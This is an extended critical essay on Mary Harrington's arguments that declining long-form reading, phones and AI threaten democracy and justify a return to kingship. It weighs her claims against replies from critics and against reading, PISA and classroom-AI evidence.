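*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) examined students learning to write mathematical proofs. Those with earlier access to AI tools earned higher homework marks, but their marks on the next exam, which they took without AI, did not differ significantly from other students' marks. Later, when students could choose how much to use the tools, those who used the chatbot most tended to get lower exam marks. This pattern is easy to misread, because students with less confidence in their own ability also used the chatbot more, and some of them may already have been struggling.

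If the least confident students rely most on chatbots, the gap between them and other students could grow, which bears on the split Harrington describes. Two studies that Contractor and Reyes cite differ on who gains. In one, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, which suggests that people need some skill before they can learn from AI. In the other, adults with less education kept some of their gains when they no longer had the AI. The undergraduates in the main experiment attended Middlebury College, a selective institution whose students Harrington would probably expect to do well.

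Delegating work to AI seems harmful, while being tutored by it seems to help, at least over days or months. Atrophy in Harrington's sense would take years to appear, and ChatGPT has been available for only four years.

### "The King and the Swarm"

Harrington cites the Microsoft survey in "The King and the Swarm" as a small part of a much larger argument. First Things, an American religious magazine, had put the essay online by 15 July 2025, about a fortnight before the op-ed appeared, and printed it in the August/September issue.

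Harrington begins with the medieval idea that a king is to his realm as the head is to the body. Medieval thinkers also held, following Aristotle, that everything has a form that makes it what it is (its formal cause) and an end toward which it is directed (its final cause). Print undermined this view. Through print, large numbers of people learned to analyse, to cultivate an inner life and to doubt authority, and in England the upheaval led to the beheading of Charles I and, after 1688, to a constitutional monarchy. Scientists came to see nature as particles that combine without any purpose, and on her account political thinkers likewise came to see a people as individuals who combine of their own accord.

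Harrington puts the peak of long-form reading in the late nineteenth century. By the time every adult could vote, radio and television were displacing print. Leaders quietly kept the important decisions for officials and used mass media to win approval for them afterwards.

Digital media then complete the damage. Harrington calls the change a "putsch" because it undoes what print built, and says nobody can reverse it. People who read on screens lose the habit of linear analysis, but she thinks they become more sensitive to patterns, images and symbols. They expect to find form and purpose behind the patterns, so they do not believe officials who say policy simply emerges from procedures, treaties and consultation with "stakeholders". They suspect someone else is directing it, and she thinks they are correct. Her main example of the swarm is Joe Biden's presidency, which she describes as an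 empty shell that bureaucrats operated.

At the end of the essay, Harrington turns to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. They may shrink the administrative class, which some conservatives would welcome as the end of big government. Harrington expects "big government mediated by big data", with software doing the administrators' work and nobody answerable for it. She argues that such a regime could not feel friendship for the people it ruled. Here she draws on Thomas Aquinas, who held that a good king shows friendship by attending to the common welfare. She thinks only a human ruler can do that, so the king "may be our least bad option". If the machines take over as she expects, she believes his return will be "urgently necessary".

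She says the ruler need not be called a monarch, but must be able both to reason about policy and to command loyalty through images and symbols, in what Ong called secondary orality. Her closest living example is Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador.

In 2022, The American Conservative reported that Harrington said she preferred liberal democracy and was only describing its decline. Now she was recommending a replacement. This change reconciles the great leader and the faceless procedure of the earlier essay, since the leader is now the remedy for the procedure.

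### From less reading to a king

Her worry about machine administration does not depend on her claims about reading. A claimant can question an official who refuses a benefit, and a minister can dismiss that official. If a dozen programs jointly produce the refusal, there may be nobody to question, which would be just as bad in a country of devoted readers. But the remedy is a named person whom the public can hold responsible, and an elected minister already fits that description.

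Harrington argues that in a democracy, rulers and ruled can safely treat each other as adversaries because voters can remove a government they dislike. Voters cannot remove a permanent bureaucracy, so she thinks the hostility becomes dangerous. The same objection applies to a king, who differs from a minister mainly in that he stays and cannot be voted out.

She relies on political friendship to solve this, writing that it is the hardest thing to fake over time in the intimate, fast-moving world of digital media. Two weeks later, in the op-ed, she expected demagogues to flourish in the same world, among voters prone to conspiracy theories. Her best defence is probably that a poor judge of policy can still be a good judge of character. But a conspiracy theory is largely a belief about who is secretly in charge, and she credits pattern-minded people with answering that question correctly. Her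 anecdotes about their sense for patterns give no reason to think that the patterns they find are real.

El Salvador under Bukele shows what is at risk. At the end of July 2025 its legislature abolished presidential term limits. Bukele's supporters can point to his popularity, but Salvadorans will need other protections if a later president, or Bukele himself in ten years, does not act in their interests.

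It is also unclear whether democracy needs a reading public. India held its first general election in 1951–52, when fewer than one Indian in five could read. Harrington could reply that the lawyers and politicians who built Indian democracy had read deeply. But that would mean a democracy can survive with a reading elite, and she accepts that her king would need long-form thinking too. If a small class of readers is enough for good monarchy, she has to explain why it is not enough for an elected government.

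The essay is also hard to reconcile with the op-ed's concern for people without power. In the op-ed she presents it as an injustice that the rich will keep the ability to think at length while the poor lose it. In First Things she writes that reducing the people's direct role in decisions "may well be in the people's best interests", and assigns government to a ruler or small elite who can still read. She does say that ordinary people are not stupid and that their leaders do not love them. But under this arrangement the poor would lose both the ability to think at length and the vote they might have used to make someone address that loss.

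Jacobs replied in *rescue me, O Leviathan*, which reads the essay as a longing for an all-powerful protector. He compares her king to the Overlords in Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, who arrive on Earth with children resting trustfully in their arms and end up destroying almost everyone. He writes that the powerful are never going to be our friends. If that were always true, it would count against elected leaders too, so it is not a reason to choose either a king or a parliament over the other.

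Gene Veith, an American Lutheran writer, makes a more useful objection in Patheos' *Advanced Technology Makes Us More Primitive*. He agrees that electronic media weaken the habits of print but doubts that they lead back to the Middle Ages, whose theologians were highly literate and "rationalistic to a fault". He expects something more like the centuries after the fall of Rome, when tribes fought one another and minor chieftains called themselves kings. This is a serious problem for Harrington, because the ideas of form and purpose that she hopes to recover reached medieval Europe through men like Aquinas, who spent their lives reading and arguing over difficult texts, and getting better at reading memes will not produce such thinkers. Veith adds that most kings were bad and that their subjects had no good way to replace them, whereas voters can remove a politician.

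### The middle class and the July 2026 article

Harrington's UnHerd article of 9 July 2026, a response to Rose Horowitch's Atlantic cover story on the end of mass literacy, is gloomier and adds an economic step to the argument. Harrington argues that mass literacy helped to create a broad middle class, which the loss of industry had already weakened. AI now threatens to centralise power further and to obliterate "what's left of the middle class: its knowledge workers". Without an active middle class, she argues, nobody will maintain the local organisations on which constituency politics depends, and without literacy voters cannot weigh campaign promises. She expects a permanent ruling oligarchy or perhaps a permanent ruler, and ends by asking whether the British royal family is "up to the job".

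In 2025 she feared the swarm, a system of machines with nobody in charge, but in 2026 she describes an "unimaginably wealthy aristocracy" of identifiable people who employ lobbyists. If a few rich people end up controlling the AI, the problem will be that they answer to no one else, and a permanent ruler could easily be one of them. Competition law or taxation would address that problem more directly than a king would. She also no longer mentions the friendship between ruler and ruled, on which the earlier essay depended.

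The economic step is the least developed part of the article, which gives no employment figures. If AI reduces office work, much of the loss may fall on young graduates, because employers can decline to hire them. These graduates would otherwise have become the next generation of the middle class. Harrington assumes that a shrinking middle class will withdraw from politics, but graduates who cannot find the work they trained for might equally become more active in it.

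Harrington's next book, *The King and the Swarm*, takes its title from the First Things essay. Swift Press has announced it for 3 June 2027. According to the publisher's summary, Harrington will argue that people have already merged with their machines through a worldwide mesh of digital sensors that includes their phones. The summary lists politics, sex, family and consciousness among the things this merger has changed, but does not mention monarchy.

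## Responses from August 2025 to November 2026

The few published replies to Harrington's op-ed came from a blog, a chess website, an Argentine newspaper and a student paper. No scholar or major outlet appears to have answered it directly. Two other journalists, James Marriott and Rose Horowitch, made nearly the same case and were at the center of a much larger dispute. Most of the critics were answering those two, but many of the objections also apply to Harrington.

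### Replies to the op-ed

Doug Muder, who writes The Weekly Sift, replied on 4 August 2025. He accepts that democracy is in danger if citizens cannot think at length. Borrowing from the conservative columnist George Will, he argues that governments shape their people's character, and that a democracy that fails to produce capable citizens destroys its own foundation. But he has reservations, partly because older people have always blamed new media for muddled thinking. In the early 1600s Cervantes mocked a man whose head was full of the cheap romances that printing had made available, and critics expected comic books and television to ruin Muder's own generation. Muder, who grew up in a factory worker's family, has also long distrusted studies in which well-educated sociologists find that professional families raise children better.

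Earlier false alarms about media are a reason to ask for good evidence for Harrington's claim that phones do a new kind of damage, but they cannot show that the claim is false. She would probably deny that those alarms were false, since in First Things she treats radio and television as the start of the same decline. Her position is consistent, but it makes the smartphone only the latest cause, and it means that a child who watched television all afternoon in 1975 was already losing the habit Harrington wants to protect.

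Muder's distrust of the sociologists bears on Harrington's claim about class. His only evidence is his own background, but the American survey of reading for pleasure partly supports him, since poorer children read for about as many minutes a day as richer ones.

He concludes that if the people are to rule, "every child should be educated like an heir to the throne". He does not explain how schools would do this, but the idea is a clear alternative to rule by a literate few, which Harrington had proposed three weeks earlier in First Things.

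Two other replies mostly repeated the warning. Blanco, who sits on the International Chess Federation's Chess in Education Commission, endorsed it without adding evidence. *¿Pensar se está convirtiendo en un lujo?*, an unsigned analysis in La Voz de San Justo, adds that schools in many places, including Argentina, have restricted or banned phones in class. This bears on Harrington's argument about money because a rule at a state school covers poor pupils as well as rich ones and costs their parents nothing. But such rules may not help pupils much. In *The Death of Print and the End of Democracy?*, a review of Marriott's later book in The Common Reader, Henry Oliver writes that attainment rises only minimally where schools ban phones.

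The 15-year-old who wrote in the Skyline Post found the op-ed insightful but thought it ignored the pandemic and AI and left out that children go online to be entertained. The student wrote that children who were toddlers during Covid-19 grew used to screens as company. This would give Harrington's trend a different cause, and the largest jump in screen time among 8- to 12-year-olds did come during the pandemic.

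The figures on reading fit the student's explanation less well. Young (2026), in *The Death of Reading Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, reports that the share of American 13-year-olds who read for fun every day or almost every day fell from 35 per cent in 1984 to 27 per cent in 2012, 17 per cent in 2020 and 14 per cent in 2025. The 2020 figure was collected in late 2019, so most of the fall since 2012 came before any school closed.

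The student complains that companies are preparing to replace people with AI, when it should give them time for art and rest. Harrington discussed job losses in her July 2026 UnHerd article.

### Marriott and Horowitch

Marriott, a columnist for the London *Times*, published his essay on 19 September 2025, less than two months after the op-ed. He argues that the spread of reading in the eighteenth century helped to produce the modern world and that the smartphone is now undoing it. He cites the same OECD findings on adult literacy as evidence. The essay received almost 22,000 likes on Substack, and he expanded it into a book, *The New Dark Ages* (2026).

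The book also contains Harrington's argument about class. In a passage quoted by The Common Reader, Marriott writes that the very rich can keep their children away from addictive screens, while poorer parents who work several jobs and cannot pay for childcare do not have that luxury. His examples are a Waldorf school popular with Silicon Valley executives and Steve Jobs's family dinners without iPads. He fears that ordinary citizens will become as helpless and credulous as "the subjects of a medieval king". Harrington shares this fear but proposes rule by a king as the remedy.

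Horowitch's cover story for the August 2026 issue of The Atlantic was called "The End of Reading Is Here". In a passage that Newport quotes and "fervently" agrees with, she predicts that the decline of reading will change people's thoughts, politics and culture as much as the arrival of reading did. She also thinks that deep thinking will become rarer and more important as people use AI to avoid writing. This is close to the claim in Harrington's title, but Harrington's op-ed was about phones.

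The story annoyed some specialists. In *Three Theses On the Literacy Crisis*, Aleo (2026) calls literacy "the moral panic du jour". Young mainly replies to Horowitch, but also links to "The King and the Swarm" as an example of the warning that liberalism cannot survive without readers.

### When the age of reading was

Jacobs asked in 2022 what level reading had declined from, and several critics of Marriott and Horowitch later asked the same thing. Young lists past alarms, from *Why Johnny Can't Read* in 1955 to Allan Bloom's complaint in 1987 that students had lost the taste for books. The Atlantic itself warned in 1991 that badly read students were a danger to democracy. Horowitch answers that those who raised the earlier alarms may have been "merely early", and Harrington could make the same argument. Young's figures give it some support. Daily reading among 13-year-olds fell by eight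 percentage points in the 28 years to 2012 and by ten in the next eight years.

For adults, the baseline is much less certain. The Common Reader repeats a Gallup finding, quoted by Gore Vidal in 1965, that half of American adults never read a book after leaving school. Young mentions a survey cited in 1990, in which nearly 60 per cent of Americans had not finished a book in the past year and most of the rest had read only one. Yet Gallup's average for 1990 was 15.3 books a person. For both to be right, the remaining fifth of the population would have had to read about 75 books each. Harrington writes in First Things that only 54 per cent of Americans read a book in the last year, which is an improvement if the survey cited in 1990 was right.

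Gallup's average was 14.5 books in 2001 and 14.6 in 2025. These figures could still fit Harrington's argument, though they seem to count against it, because a few people who read a great deal can keep the average steady while everyone else stops reading. Her "elite subcultures" would produce that pattern.

The evidence about children has become stronger since Harrington wrote. Davies (2026), in *The Right Words in the Right Order*, reports the latest results from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. Average reading scores across the OECD peaked around 2012 and have since dropped by the equivalent of a year and a half of learning. These results support what Harrington said about children, which the OECD's adult survey could not, and the timing of the decline fits her argument.

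Davies is nevertheless wary of what he calls a panic among cultural elites and educators. He asks exactly when the age of literacy they want to revive took place, and warns that alarm about chatbots is making everything before 2022 look better than it was. PISA results cannot settle his question, because the tests began only in 2000. The fact that the worried people are professors and writers does little to weaken Harrington's case, since they would be the first to notice if students stopped reading.

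One of his examples supports her argument. The University of Chicago Law School has banned digital devices from its classrooms, and some courses at Columbia have followed. If the most selective universities protect their students' attention and others do not, the result will be the divide she predicted.

Other results are harder to explain with a theory about phones. In Spain, the share of people who read for pleasure has risen every year since 2017 and reached 66 per cent in 2025, according to a publishers' survey that The Common Reader cites. Among people aged 14 to 24 it was 75 per cent. Publishers have an interest in good news, but PISA's organisers have no such interest in England's results. Reading and maths scores there held steady and science scores improved, while scores fell in Scotland and Wales, where teenagers have the same phones.

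Oliver's explanation is that England has better schools. Harrington could accept this, since she says schooling can protect children. But if ordinary state schools can provide that protection, it is not a luxury good, and governments elsewhere could copy what those schools do.

Rushton (2026), in *Reading James Marriott's The New Dark Ages*, mainly questions the forecast. He taught at non-elite public universities for over forty years and believes that students have become worse at reading moderately difficult essays and books, but he asks whether a recent decline has to continue all the way down. In the op-ed, Harrington describes what will happen *if* it does. In First Things, she writes without this condition that nobody can reverse the change, because the internet has no "off" switch. But people can use the internet less without switching it off, and Livesey reports in Jacobin that social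 media use is already falling in Europe and Asia.

In *The real crisis of literacy*, a reply to Marriott and to an essay in The Baffler, Wilson (2025) disputes that phones have taken words away from people. He writes that messages, news, podcasts and Wikipedia filled every gap in his day before he gave up his smartphone, and that on some days his longest break from language was a few seconds in the shower. He thinks this constant exposure to words cuts people off from the physical world and from experience that words cannot capture.

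Harrington can easily answer the point about quantity, because she complains that people skim words, not that they see fewer of them. But Wilson's deeper complaint is about written language itself. Ong valued writing for separating the knower from the known, while Wilson regards much the same separation as a loss, and more time with long books would not fix it. His evidence is his own experience. He recommends getting rid of the phone and going for a walk, which would suit Harrington very well.

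### What print did for politics

Marriott begins his essay by saying that the reading revolution spilled no blood and beheaded no monarch. Griffith Review's *Gutenberg babble* objects that this is true only in the sense that nobody organised it as an uprising. It argues that print let people who had never met imagine themselves as a nation, which led to war and many beheadings. It adds that both Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* and scientific racism depended on print.

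Harrington does not make this mistake. Her history of print centres on the execution of Charles I, and she rejects the "Whig" story in which technology and freedom advance together. The main charge in the Griffith Review essay, though, is determinism, the belief that a technology fixes what a society becomes, and she is more open to that charge than Marriott. The essay recommends political theorist Langdon Winner's view that technology and culture shape each other. Harrington's op-ed is compatible with that view, since it describes families who successfully resist the phone, but her First Things essay is not, since it describes a digital change that ends modern politics whatever anyone does.

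The essay also calls Marriott's reasoning circular, because anyone who defines civilisation by literacy will see a fall in literacy as a fall in civilisation. This criticism only partly applies to Harrington, because she predicts measurable effects, such as more tribal voting and more belief in conspiracy theories. She has not shown that either is more common among people who have stopped reading.

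Nwanevu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Dying*, uses Marriott's praise of print to criticize his book. Marriott says that people get away with exaggeration much more easily in conversation than in print, so a printed book that makes this claim ought to be rigorous. Nwanevu finds that Marriott's book misleads readers about the state of reading and the threats to it. If he is right, publishing in print does not make arguments rigorous as reliably as the theory requires. Harrington's claim is about what years of reading do to a person, so one bad book does little to weaken it. But her claim depends on most of what people read rewarding careful thought.

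Most reading was probably never long-form. The Common Reader quotes Simon Eliot, a historian of reading, who thinks that by the middle of the nineteenth century the most common reading matter was probably posters, tickets, handbills, forms and newspapers. Harrington dates the peak of long-form reading to the end of that century. Both claims can be true if only a minority read long-form texts.

Several critics add examples of literate societies that went badly wrong. In *What did reading ever do for us?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), a review of Marriott's book, Alastair Benn points to the cultivated Europeans in Proust's novels, whose reading left them unprepared for the twentieth century. Young grew up in the Soviet Union, a totalitarian state where people loved books. These cases show that reading does not guarantee freedom. Marriott concedes this, and Harrington's argument does not depend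 on denying it.

Oliver asks how much reading a democracy needs. He notes that the scientific revolution depended on a small network of correspondents, not on a literate public, and he suspects that a minority of serious readers could keep liberal democracy alive. If he is right, that would undermine Harrington's political forecast but not her complaint about injustice, because those readers would still come mainly from families with money.

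### Readers, libraries and technology companies

Doug Belshaw, in *What we mean by 'literacy' changes over time*, accuses Horowitch of blaming the victims and complains that she does not discuss the business models of large technology companies. Harrington has largely met this objection about the cause of the decline. In the passages of the op-ed that The Weekly Sift quotes, she writes that companies design social media to be addictive, and she blames the industry by comparing its products with junk food. But she also recommends an "ascetic approach to cognitive fitness", and Belshaw could fairly object that this relies on the people the industry targets to solve a public problem through self-discipline.

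In *Literate communities have always looked different to their critics*, a reply to Marriott, Belshaw proposes a rival cause. Nearly 800 public libraries closed in England between 2010 and 2019, and cuts shut more than half of youth clubs. Children without books at home tend to find them elsewhere, so he blames the politicians who closed the libraries. This would explain a widening gap between rich and poor without reference to phones.

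England, however, fits his argument poorly. The literacy of its 16- to 24-year-olds rose between the two rounds of the OECD survey, over roughly the same years, and the spread of adult scores did not change significantly. Library closures and phones may each have deprived people of the pleasure of reading without lowering their test scores.

Belshaw also rejects the idea that book reading is the only literacy that counts. He says reading tests miss skills such as organising a campaign online or working out how a platform selects content. He notes that Marriott blames screens for Donald Trump and Boris Johnson but does not mention Zohran Mamdani or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who used social media to win support for the left.

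This bears on Harrington's prediction about demagogues. She could reply that short video favours vivid personalities in every party, and that a campaign Belshaw likes may still win through clips. But then the medium alone does not determine whether the winner is a demagogue, and she would have to explain what does.

### AI and a new inequality

Oliver thinks AI might replace some of what reading did. In The Common Reader he argues that current AI systems reliably express liberal Enlightenment values, so people who depend on them might absorb those values much as people who could not read once listened to newspapers read aloud. He adds that this depends on the limits companies put on their systems. Harrington made the same point about those limits in 2022, but she saw a transfer of power to people nobody had chosen, while Oliver is mildly reassured. Her unease is reasonable, because a company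 can change a chatbot's values in its next release.

In *What Will AI Do To Our Minds?*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) thinks that AI's damage to people's thinking may matter more than any productivity gain. Universities are returning to handwritten exams because students use AI to write their essays, but he worries that students who let a chatbot answer for them never learn to reason from evidence. He fears the harm may be almost impossible to undo when this happens during basic education. He sees AI as a faster stage of a process that began with Google search and continued with smartphones, and Harrington connects AI to earlier digital media in the same way.

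Krugman then asks whether cognitive losses from AI will lead to a new form of inequality, but only paying subscribers can read his answer. Harrington would say yes, since she believes AI is already dividing its users.

A theoretical model in *Cognitive Debt* (2026) gives a reason to expect the reverse. In the model, AI multiplies what a person's own skill can produce, so the same amount of AI is worth more to a highly skilled person. Skilled people therefore use AI more, and their unaided ability declines faster. It may eventually fall below that of people who started out less skilled. Wide differences in skill also increase the total damage in a crisis, which *Cognitive Debt* presents as a reason for policies that keep everyone above a minimum level of unaided ability.

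Harrington assumes that people with advantages will protect themselves from AI, as rich parents do with phones, whereas in the model those advantages make them the most tempted to use it. The little evidence from classrooms tends to support her view, since among the students learning to write proofs, those with less confidence in their ability used the chatbot more. But less confident students are not necessarily less skilled, and lawyers or programmers whose employers expect them to use AI all day may have less freedom to abstain than students do.
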